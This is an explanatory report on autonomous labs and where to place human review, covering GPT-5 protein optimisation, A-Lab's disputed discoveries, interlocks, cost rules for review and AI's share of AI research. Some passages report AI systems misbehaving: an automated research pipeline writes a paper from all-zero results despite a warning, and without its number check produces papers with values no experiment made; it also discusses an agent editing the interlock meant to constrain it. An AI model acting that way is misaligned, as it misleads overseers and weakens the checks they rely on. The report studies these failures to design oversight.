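Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months and cut the cost of the protein to about 40 per cent below an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) says the work took six months, which may include preparation. The companies' own paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab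 to optimize the cost and titer*, also claims a 27 per cent increase in protein concentration.

The 27 per cent increase in protein explains only part of the 40 per cent fall in cost per gram. If the mixture had cost the same, the fall would have been 21 per cent (1 − 1/1.27), so the mixture itself must also have become about 24 per cent cheaper. GPT-5 therefore seems to have found cheaper ingredients or proportions as well as more productive ones.

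The paper had not been peer reviewed when Michigan Public covered it in June, and both companies have a commercial interest in its results because they sell what it describes. But Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the benchmark, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

People had a larger role here than one might guess from the number of mixtures. Ginkgo's staff still handled reagents and refined the protocols. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Michigan Public that people are needed to supply the right questions and constraints. Constraints mattered, for example, when the team gave GPT-5 access to new reagents. The model tried to fit in as many as it could, and changed the amount of water in the mixture to do so.

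The four questions that Xu and colleagues ask about any such laboratory have similar answers for the two systems:

| Question | AutoDNA | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the objective? | The user, in a typed request | The researchers |
| Who chose the next experiment? | The agents, including which conditions to vary | GPT-5, within limits that people set |
| Who handled execution and recovery? | Robots ran the steps and agents rerouted work around busy instruments; people restocked and repaired | Robots ran the reactions; people handled reagents and refined protocols |
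| Who gave the verdict? | The agents, by a measure the user had named; researchers then checked the product | Instruments measured the protein; researchers compared it with the benchmark |

*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates a system by the largest feedback loop it can reliably close without a person. By that standard, both systems reach the third of four levels, at which a system adjusts its physical experiments in response to their results. The fourth level requires a system to set its own scientific agenda, which neither tried to do.

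### What the robots cannot yet do

AutoDNA moves small volumes of liquid between tubes of known shape. Much of chemistry is less predictable. Powders clump, oils stick to the vessel, crystals block needles, and some molecules take experienced chemists months to make. Xu and colleagues consider handling that depends on touch an unsolved problem, because without calibrated force sensors no one can know how hard a robot pressed on a sample. A person still has to do such work, or redesign it so that a robot can do it.

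Recovery is also limited. When two AutoDNA users needed the same heater, the agents resolved the scheduling conflict by choosing from a known set of alternatives and moving one job to another instrument that could do the heating. They could not fix a different fault, in which the DNA strands lost letters. Wu and colleagues suspect that the magnetic beads holding the DNA had clumped, and they left the problem for future work.

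Some faults don't stop the run. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples among the problems of automated biology. Xu and colleagues explain that these are hard to trace with software because the experiment the software commanded, the one that physically happened and the one the instruments observed can all differ. Suppose the planner orders 10 microlitres of enzyme, but a bubble in the pipette reduces this to 7 and the yield comes out low. The planner treats the recipe as bad and moves away from it, since the low yield alone doesn't show whether the recipe or the delivery needs fixing.

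A technician might notice the bubble. A laboratory can also catch it without a technician, by weighing the tube or by running a reference sample with a known result in every batch. But someone has to think of these checks, and they cover only the faults that person had in mind.

Some organisations want to keep people at the bench. At FutureHouse, a philanthropically funded group that builds AI for biology, human scientists and AI systems work together in the laboratory, according to the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*.

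### The A-Lab's new materials

A lab that runs an experiment perfectly must still work out what the experiment produced. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powders, heats them in furnaces and identifies the products from how they scatter X-rays. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

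Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. One recurrent error arose because the automated analysis was not good enough to tell apart two kinds of crystal that can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern. The A-Lab's targets were often ordered crystals, in which each metal has its own set of positions. Leeman and colleagues argued that in many of the actual products, two metals probably shared the same positions at random, and that chemists already knew of those disordered compounds.

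Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the *Nature* paper was later corrected. The robots had made real substances, so the error was in judging the results, the last of Xu and colleagues' four questions. Adam, an older robot scientist that reported discoveries about yeast in 2009, avoided this problem through a slow process. It proposed and tested its own hypotheses, and people then confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*.

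Planning has changed the most since 2023. The A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round, and AutoDNA's agents choose which conditions to vary. But the later successes do not show that machines have become good at identifying unknown products. AutoDNA's stored sentence could be checked against the original, and Ginkgo's instruments measured an expected protein. A laboratory looking for new antibiotics would be more like the A-Lab, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A chemist should therefore confirm any unfamiliar product, preferably with a second kind of measurement.

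### AI guidance for people at the bench

Where robots fail, AI could guide a person through the physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together simulated a longer virology procedure, and the main endpoint was whether they completed the core tasks.

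Only four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few finishers, AI could plausibly have done anything from lowering the completion rate by about ten percentage points to raising it by seven, so the trial cannot show that AI made no difference.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. Even that difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.059).

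The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about experienced technicians who need help with one unfamiliar step, and no evidence about robots, which don't have to learn manual skills such as pipetting. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial has tested 2026 models. A company that wants to replace a trained technician with a novice and a chatbot would need to run its own test first.

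### Hazardous reactions and pathogens

A robot that can do a task well may still need someone's permission, because some faults injure people. Many reactions give off heat, which makes them run faster and release even more heat. A small tube loses this heat quickly, but larger vessels have less cooling surface for their volume. A recipe that was harmless in a thousand tiny tests can therefore boil over in a ten-litre reactor. A planner that has results only from the tiny tests has no data on heating at larger scales, so a process chemist should approve each increase in scale until the laboratory has measured the heat.

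An experiment on pathogens can be dangerous even when every step runs correctly. Suppose the antibiotic company asks a planner to find conditions in which its target bacterium survives treatment, to understand resistance. The planner could end up selecting for more resistant bacteria while staying within every limit on temperature and volume. Biosafety committees review such plans before the work begins. A laboratory that takes typed requests from strangers also cannot assume that they understand the danger or mean well. Wu and colleagues want AutoDNA to serve wider communities of non-experts, which makes it more important to screen requests before the robots start. The strands in their demonstration were far too short to be dangerous.

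### Why the BASE scale stops short of full autonomy

Large shared facilities have a different problem, the cost of a fault. At a synchrotron or a neutron source, visiting scientists use intense beams to examine materials, usually for 48 to 96 hours at a time. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes the BASE scale for these facilities:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
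|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | Responds to direct control | Align the sample, take the measurements and manage the data |
| 1: scripted | Follows a fixed list of commands, even if the sample fails | Write the list and interpret the data |
| 2: reflexive | Adjusts focus or alignment from simple sensor readings | Choose what to measure |
| 3: heuristic | Looks for features the user has defined, within set limits | Take over when conditions leave those limits |
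| 4: supervisory | Plans a campaign across many samples | Can veto significant changes |
| 5: autonomous | Forms hypotheses, tests them and revises its model | Do not intervene |

Le Houx considers Level 5 a reasonable ambition for a laboratory that owns its equipment but an "unacceptable operational risk" for a national facility. An agent that steers hardware can drive a motor into a detector, ruin a one-off sample holder or lose the beam, and the repairs would take time from everyone else who has booked the machine. The experiments also vary so much from week to week that an agent may soon encounter conditions outside its training, and a visiting team doesn't have days to spare for teaching it.

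A further risk is that an agent seeking surprising data may pursue errors from a faulty detector, because those are surprising too. Le Houx would require the agent to check the instrument's calibration before accepting any anomaly as a discovery. Experiments that push a material towards an unknown kind of failure would stay at Level 3, with a person validating the result.

Le Houx requires a safety case for Level 4 and describes the operator at that level as a human in the loop. In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who can only veto is on the loop, unless the agent waits for their answer.

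The advice is based on reasoning about costs, since the BASE scale is a proposal and Le Houx reports no accident rates at any level. The advice could be different for a beamline with cheap, replaceable parts. Le Houx also cites the A-Lab as a demonstration of Level 5, which is an awkward example because there is a dispute over what the lab had made.

### Interlocks and human approvers

An *interlock* is a device that physically prevents an action unless a condition is met, like the switch that stops a microwave oven when the door opens. Le Houx wants facilities to rely on interlocks for hardware movement, so that an unsafe command fails no matter who or what sent it.

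Speed is one reason. Le Houx gives a rule for how fast a control system must respond:

*total delay ≤ time scale of the event ÷ safety factor*

If a crack grows by 1 micrometre a second and scientists want to track it to within a tenth of a micrometre, it grows that far in a tenth of a second. With a safety factor of 10, the system has 10 milliseconds to measure, decide and move. People take about 200 milliseconds to react even to a simple signal, so nobody could approve each move in time.

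An interlock also checks every command the same way, whereas a person's attention can lapse from boredom. But it only checks what a sensor can measure against a limit that somebody set beforehand.

| Hazard | Better safeguard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm is about to hit a detector | Interlock | The safe positions are known and the arm moves quickly |
| A door opens while the X-ray beam is on | Interlock | A switch can detect it every time |
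| A reaction passes its temperature limit | Interlock | Cooling has to start at once |
| A recipe combines two reagents that release a toxic gas | Person, helped by software | The danger lies in the combination, before any sensor can detect it |
| A request could produce a dangerous organism | Person or committee | The danger depends on biology and purpose |
| A test would use up an irreplaceable sample | Person | Somebody must decide whether the result is worth it |

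The software that an interlock guards against should not be able to change the interlock. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, relied on software alone for safety checks that earlier models had also made with hardware. If an AI agent can edit an interlock's temperature limit, it can remove the safeguard by mistake.

Le Houx hasn't fully settled who would pay for a failure. In one passage, the facility is liable whenever its interlocks let an unsafe command through. A later formula divides liability according to how surprising the accident was to the facility's simulator:

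*surprise = −ln(probability the simulator gave to the outcome)*

Suppose the threshold is 5. If the simulator gave the collision a 20 per cent probability, the surprise is 1.6, and the user pays for ignoring the warning. If the probability was 1 in 10,000, the surprise is 9.2, and the facility pays for a misleading simulator. But in the first case the interlock also let the command through, so the earlier rule would make the facility liable. A facility would have to choose between the two rules before letting visitors bring their own agents.

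## How can a team decide where to put a person?

An interlock can keep a robot arm away from a detector, but no sensor can tell the antibiotic company whether a report's conclusion is sound. The company also has too few scientists to approve everything its AI systems produce. It can decide where to use them in four steps:

1. List the decisions that rely on an AI system's output.
2. Mark the reserved decisions, and note which law, rule or policy reserves each one.
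3. For every other decision, estimate how often the AI is wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it in time, and how easily a reviewer could find it.
4. Choose between approval of every output, approval of uncertain cases, checks on a sample, and automatic checks alone.

The entries in the list should be narrow. "Review the AI's reports" is too broad, because a report contains calculations, references and a conclusion, and AI is not equally good at all three. Kosmos, for example, was much better at calculation than at interpretation. "Are the figures right?" and "Do the figures show that the compound works?" should be separate entries, possibly with different reviewers.

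In the second step, the company should check the wording of each rule, because a decision stays on the list for step 3 if the law makes only "the sponsor" responsible for it.

The FDA's draft method rates a model's risk in words such as "medium" and "high", which is enough to rank the remaining decisions roughly. The company needs numbers to find out whether a particular review is worth its cost.

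### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose AI writes the reports on the company's laboratory experiments, and a promising report sends a compound into an animal study. The company has made these estimates:

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of AI reports that are wrong | 2% |
| *d* | Catch rate, which the company measured with planted errors | 60% |
| *H* | Harm when a wrong report passes | $500,000, the price of a study on a useless compound |
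| *c* | Cost of one review | $400 of a scientist's time |
| *f* | Share of sound reports that reviewers reject | 5% |
| *F* | Cost of rejecting a sound report | $2,000 to repeat the experiment |

Without a review, the average loss per report is *p·H*, or $10,000. With a review, the company always pays *c*. It still suffers *H* if the AI is wrong and the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *d*). It pays *F* if the reviewer rejects a sound report, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)*f*. The average loss is then:

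*c + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fF* = $400 + $4,000 + $98 = $4,498

The review pays if this is less than *p·H*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*H* from both sides leaves a simpler rule:

*p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·F*

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review, including false alarms. Here the review prevents $6,000 of harm for $498, so it saves the company $5,502 per report.

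The estimates don't have to be precise. The harm, *H*, is often the hardest to estimate, but if the other numbers stay the same, the review pays for itself as long as *H* is more than $41,500. The company only has to be confident that a wasted animal study costs more than that.

The same calculation gives the error rate at which the review stops paying:

*break-even p = (c + fF) ÷ (dH + fF)* = $500 ÷ $300,100 ≈ 0.17%

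The company should therefore keep reviewing every report until the AI gets fewer than about one in 600 wrong. An AI with 99 per cent accuracy would still need review at these prices, because its error rate is about six times the break-even rate.

A review is worth little if the reviewers catch few errors. Suppose they spend as long as before on each report but have stopped expecting errors, and catch only 5 per cent of them. The review then prevents $500 of harm and costs $498, so the company gains $2 per report. It would lose money on the review if the AI made even slightly fewer errors. The company would do much better to pay for a more thorough review. If an independent reading of the raw data raised the cost of a review to $1,000 but brought the catch rate back to 60 per cent, the company would gain $4,902 per report.

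Even the $2 may not be real. If managers trust approved reports and cancel the repeat experiments that used to expose mistakes, an ineffective review does more harm than no review.

### Averages that mislead

An overall catch rate can make a useless review look worthwhile, because reviewers may be best at catching the errors that matter least. Suppose the 2 per cent of reports that are wrong consist of two kinds:

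| Error | Share of reports | Harm | Catch rate | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 1.6% | $1,000 | 90% | $14 |
| Conclusion that the data do not support | 0.4% | $500,000 | 20% | $400 |

The company should work out the left side of the rule separately for each kind of error and add the results. Adding the two rows shows that each review prevents $414 of harm, which is less than the $498 it costs. The company would get a misleading figure of about $1,530 if it used the averages for all errors, which are a 76 per cent catch rate and about $100,800 of harm per error.

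*H* depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Suppose the company repeats every promising experiment before it starts an animal study, and the repeats expose nine in ten of the wrong reports at a cost of $5,000 each. The average harm of an error that gets past the reviewer falls from $500,000 to $54,500 (0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $500,000). A review with a 60 per cent catch rate then prevents only $654 of harm, barely more than the review costs. For this reason, reversible decisions often need less human approval, provided somebody finds the mistake while it can still be undone.

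Ease of checking affects both *c* and *d*. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a reference exists, but may need a day to decide whether an experiment had the right controls. Review also delays the result, and if patients are waiting for it, that delay counts toward *c*.

### Why the rule does not settle reserved decisions

Suppose an AI system judges antibiotic batches and is wrong about one in 10,000. With the other figures unchanged, a review would prevent $30 of harm and cost $500, so under the rule, the team would drop the review. A qualified person would still have to certify every batch sold in the European Union, because Article 51 makes no exception for reviews that cost more than the harm they prevent.

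Using the rule to decide what the law should reserve for people also has problems. For a first human dose, *H* would have to include a price for permanent hearing loss, and setting that price is part of the ethics committee's job. The company might also enter only its own losses and leave out most of what a patient suffers. The rule also gives no value to accountability, because it counts only the errors that a reviewer catches.

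A team can still use the rule when preparing for a reserved decision. For instance, it could decide which production records deserve a second check before they reach the qualified person.

### Chow's rule for uncertain cases

So far the company either reviews every report or reviews none. It can often do better by having a person review only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

Chow (1957) studied this choice for a machine that read printed characters and could either name a character or reject it. He gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. He published the general solution, now called *Chow's rule*, in 1970. Franc, Prusa and Voracek state in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) that under this rule a machine should decline to answer whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. *Classification with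 Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple case. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.2, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80 per cent sure.

Chow's rule is a special case of the cost rule. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule assumes whoever receives the rejected cases is always right. With perfect reviewers, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the cost rule becomes *p·H > c*. For the laboratory reports, a perfect reviewer would be worth calling whenever the chance of an error was above 0.08 per cent, but the company's real reviewers are worth calling only above 0.17 per cent. A team that overrates its reviewers will therefore send them too many cases.

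Both thresholds are so low that the company should review nearly everything. Reviewing only selected reports becomes useful when errors do less harm. Suppose a wrong report now wastes only $20,000, which raises the break-even error rate to about 4.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 reports, 20 are wrong, and the AI flags 100 as uncertain, including 15 of the wrong ones.

| Reports reviewed | Share wrong | Harm prevented per review | Cost per review | Total gain or loss |
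|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2% | $240 | $498 | −$258,000 |
| The 100 flagged | 15% | $1,800 | $485 | +$131,500 |
| The 900 others | 0.56% | $67 | $499 | −$389,500 |

With the same reviewers, AI and prices, reviewing everything would lose $258,000, while reviewing only the uncertain tenth would gain $131,500.

Some things are too hard to weigh against each other, such as a scientist's time and a patient's safety. Franc and colleagues consider two alternatives. A team can set the highest error rate it will tolerate among the outputs that nobody reviews, and automate as many as possible within that limit. Or it can set the share it wants to automate and minimise the errors in that share. They prove that in both, the best strategy is to rank the outputs by risk and send a person those above a cut-off. A team with time to review 100 reports would review the riskiest 100. The AI's confidence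 scores therefore only need to put the reports in the right order, even if a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that the AI is right nine times in ten.

Poor scores undermine all of these methods. Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that in real problems they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. If the AI tends to be overconfident about conclusions, the company could likewise set a stricter threshold for them than for calculations.

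Some cases also take more work to review than others. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives each case its own rejection cost, so a report that takes a day to check would need a higher chance of error to justify a review than one that takes ten minutes. Researchers still use the rule as a reference point for newer methods. For example, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) relates Chow's rule to its own method of handing cases to experts.

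### Samples and automatic checks

In the last example, nobody looks at the 900 reports that the AI did not flag, although five of them are wrong. Reviewing a random sample of these reports will seldom catch an error, and each review costs about $430 more than it saves. The purpose of sampling is to check whether the error rate is still as low as the company thinks.

Suppose reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors read 100 unflagged reports, and the company investigates if they find at least two errors. If the share of wrong reports had risen to 5 per cent, above the break-even point, the sample would trigger an investigation about 80 per cent of the time. If the share were still 0.56 per cent, the sample would trigger a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. Sampling suits decisions that the company can correct later, because most of the errors will already have passed by the time it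 notices a change.

Teams can often run automatic checks on every output, and these checks work best before a person gets involved. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes economics papers from existing data. Before it suggests research questions, the system checks which variables the data contain and how many values are missing. Two researchers judged 69 of the resulting 79 questions (87 per cent) feasible. When the same language model suggested 82 questions without inspecting the data, only 34 (41 per cent) were feasible. The most common problem was that a question needed variables that didn't exist.

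In Zhu and Wang's system, a researcher picks one question from the list and later decides whether to publish the paper. These are the only two human decisions in the system, and 12 of 14 runs produced a finished draft without other human help. Zhu and Wang did not test having people make different decisions, so their results are better evidence for inspecting the data first than for using exactly these two.

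An automatic check also changes the value of the human review that follows it. In the example of the reports with $500,000 at stake, suppose a program removes three quarters of the errors, leaving 0.5 per cent of the reports wrong. If reviewers still catch 60 per cent of the remaining errors, each review prevents $1,500 of harm. But the program probably removes the errors that are easiest to find. If reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the rest, each review prevents $500 of harm, which is about what it costs. The company should therefore measure the catch rate again after it adds a check.

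### An experiment with seven levels of human input

The cost rule treats each decision separately. In a research project, an early mistake can spoil the work that follows, so it also matters when a person steps in. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system of AI agents that turns a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages.

They chose ten machine-learning topics, such as how to tune a common prediction method, and ran each topic once under each of seven arrangements. An automated judge scored the papers from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance. The published acceptance rates leave out invalid runs, most of which never got as far as a draft. The last column of this table counts those runs as failures:

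| Arrangement | Stages with human input | Valid runs | Mean score | Accepted, of valid runs | Accepted, of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design and final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses and experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft and final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |
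| CoPilot | All six stages named above | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |

Counting all ten topics, CoPilot leads approval at every step by seven papers to five, a smaller gap than their rates of 87.5 and 50 per cent suggest. If the two arrangements were equally good, CoPilot would lead by at least that much about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, treating the runs as independent). The evidence that CoPilot beats having no human input is stronger, because a lead of at least seven to two would arise by chance only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

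CoPilot's advantage is clearer in the scores. It scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step and 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto, with each comparison limited to topics where both arrangements produced a valid paper.

Liu and colleagues explain that early and late input fix different problems. Before one experiment, guidance cut the design from an impractical 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Later guidance kept the papers' claims in line with their results, but could not supply results the experiments had failed to produce. Of the 13 invalid runs across all arrangements, 11 failed at the drafting stage, where the system refuses to write a paper without usable results. Counting a refusal as an ordinary failure is slightly harsh, since a company may prefer it to a bad paper.

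Liu and colleagues' explanation for Step-by-Step, that approvals at unimportant stages add noise without adding information, is less convincing. Step-by-Step covered all six of CoPilot's stages and received the same guidance there. Most of its other interventions only approved the output, and it is hard to see how those approvals could have made the papers worse. Luck may explain part of the gap, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one unlucky turn can dominate a run. In a separate test, they ran the fully automatic system three times on each topic and kept the best paper, and the mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62.

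The number of interventions is also unclear. The text gives 19 for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, while the results table gives 6 and 23. CoPilot could also pause when the system was uncertain, which might explain its 13 extra interventions, but not the six extra in Step-by-Step.

The biggest limitation is that no live person took part; an appendix explains that the interventions were scripted. The experiment tested when guidance helps and what it should contain, but not whether people would give it. Real reviewers can tire after many approvals and miss flaws that a script is written to include, so approval at every step might do even worse with them than it did here. The experiment also covered only ten machine-learning topics, so it can't show which stages matter most in laboratory work.

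### The paper in which every result was zero

On one topic, the fully automatic system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which tests a model repeatedly on data held back from its training. The system got exactly zero bias and zero variance for all eight methods it ran, and wrote a complete paper anyway.

The paper passed an automatic check meant to prevent invented results. The system records every value that its experiments produce, and rejects a paper whose abstract or results section contains a number missing from that record. The zeros were in the record because the faulty experiment had produced them. The check can't establish whether a recorded number answers the research question.

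Another automatic check had warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued. The paper scored 4.0, just below the mark for acceptance. In the CoPilot run, the system received scripted guidance to make sure the methods gave different results. That paper compared nine procedures, found real differences between them and scored 8.0.

A scientist who looked at the results would probably have noticed eight rows of zeros, but making the existing warning stop the run until somebody dealt with it would have taken less work. A person is more useful for finding failures that nobody has thought to write a check for. This comparison can't show how well a person would find those, because the script included a question about the fault that ruined the automatic run.

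The number check was still worth having. When Liu and colleagues removed it in a separate test, acceptances rose from three papers in ten to five in ten, but three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced. The automated judge's acceptance of those three is a reason to be careful with the acceptance rates in the main experiment too.

The system's method for choosing when to pause has a similar weakness. Like Chow's rule, it refers a decision to a person when estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. It then adjusts the threshold based on past approvals, so that the system pauses less often at stages where people nearly always approve. If they approve because they have stopped reading, the system will still pause less and less often.

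### Sorting the decisions in the antibiotic project

The company will choose its target bacterium only once, so it has no error rate or catch rate for that decision. But a few weeks of its experts' time is little compared with years of work on the wrong target, so even a small chance that they would spot a mistake justifies involving them. Choosing compounds for screening doesn't justify the same involvement, because each choice commits few resources, the next round can correct a bad one, and waiting for approval would leave the robots idle.

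For capability gaps, the last column of the table lists the evidence that should lead the company to reconsider. How much of that evidence it needs before removing a gate is a separate question.

| Decision | Reason for a person | Human involvement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bacterium and weakness to attack | Probable capability gap | Scientists choose from candidates that AI lists | A fair test in which AI chooses as well as experts |
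| Whether a literature summary is accurate | Capability gap | Automatic check of references, and a person reads a sample | An error rate in the sample that crosses the break-even point |
| Which compounds to screen next | None, within safe limits | A chemist sets the limits and stays on the loop | A new hazard or a new kind of chemistry |
| Whether the analysis code works | Small capability gap | Automatic tests, and a person examines failures | Errors that the tests miss |
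| Whether the data show that the compound works | Capability gap | A scientist approves every conclusion | Evidence that AI interprets such data as well as scientists do |
| Whether to make the compound in a larger vessel | Capability gap, with a risk of injury | A process chemist approves each increase, and an interlock limits the temperature | Measurements of the heat at that scale |
| Whether to sign the final report of an animal safety study | Reserved by 21 CFR 58.33 | The study director signs | An amendment to the regulation |
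| Whether to give the first human dose | Reserved, and also a capability gap | An ethics committee votes and regulators review the application | New rules for the decision; better predictions would change only the evidence |
| Whether a tablet is defective | Capability gap in uncertain cases | An inspector examines tablets that the model marks as undecided | A new test for each type of defect, or a change to the tablet |
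| How serious a production deviation is | Capability gap | A person independently rates the high-risk cases and a sample of the others | Measured error and catch rates, or a new site |
| Whether to certify an EU batch | Reserved by Directive 2001/83/EC, Article 51 | A qualified person certifies it | An amendment to the directive |

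## How might the division of labour shift?

Most of the people in the antibiotic project are involved because AI can't yet do their work well enough, so they could hand over more of it as AI improves. AI companies have published the best measurements of how quickly this can happen, because they track how much of their own research AI does.

### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype *R&D Automation Index*, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which came from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0 AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 AI would find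 a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. By then more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. OpenAI also reports that the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents complete rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Anthropic drew its estimates from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists for measuring this. If the models overrated Claude's share of the work, 26 per cent is too high. The rise since February could still be real if they overrated it equally in both months, but outsiders can't check whether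 they did.

Because the index measures work rather than decisions, a task counts as AL4 whether it stops for the supervisor's approval or goes ahead while the supervisor watches. The 26 per cent therefore includes tasks with a person in the loop and tasks with a person on the loop, in unknown proportions.

### Has the research become faster?

Giving AI more of the work does not necessarily speed up research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for acceleration, which is met when AI helps to double the pace at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. This is different from doubling each researcher's productivity.

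In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The research organisation METR, which saw an unredacted version of the company's risk report, was less sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

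On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it expects a sustained doubling but does not claim to have observed one. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company called this uncertain.

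METR also made its own estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still direct the process, and most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant.

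The 1.9 figure warrants caution for several reasons. Infobae notes that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Readers also cannot check the full case, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup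 would help other developers go faster.

Forecasts vary widely. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed expected much less, estimating that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and would raise it to 2.5 times by March 2027. For science as a whole, King thinks progress towards the goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. The trend stalls in one of Anthropic's scenarios, though The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely. Forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 per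 cent in 2026.

### How many clean outputs are enough?

A company can decide when to remove a gate by counting its own AI's errors, without trusting any of these forecasts.

Suppose scientists check *n* reports thoroughly and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

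*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

| Reports checked, with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 300 reports contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. The antibiotic company's break-even rate for reviewing reports was 0.17 per cent, so it needs about 1,800 error-free reports to conclude that its error rate is probably below that.

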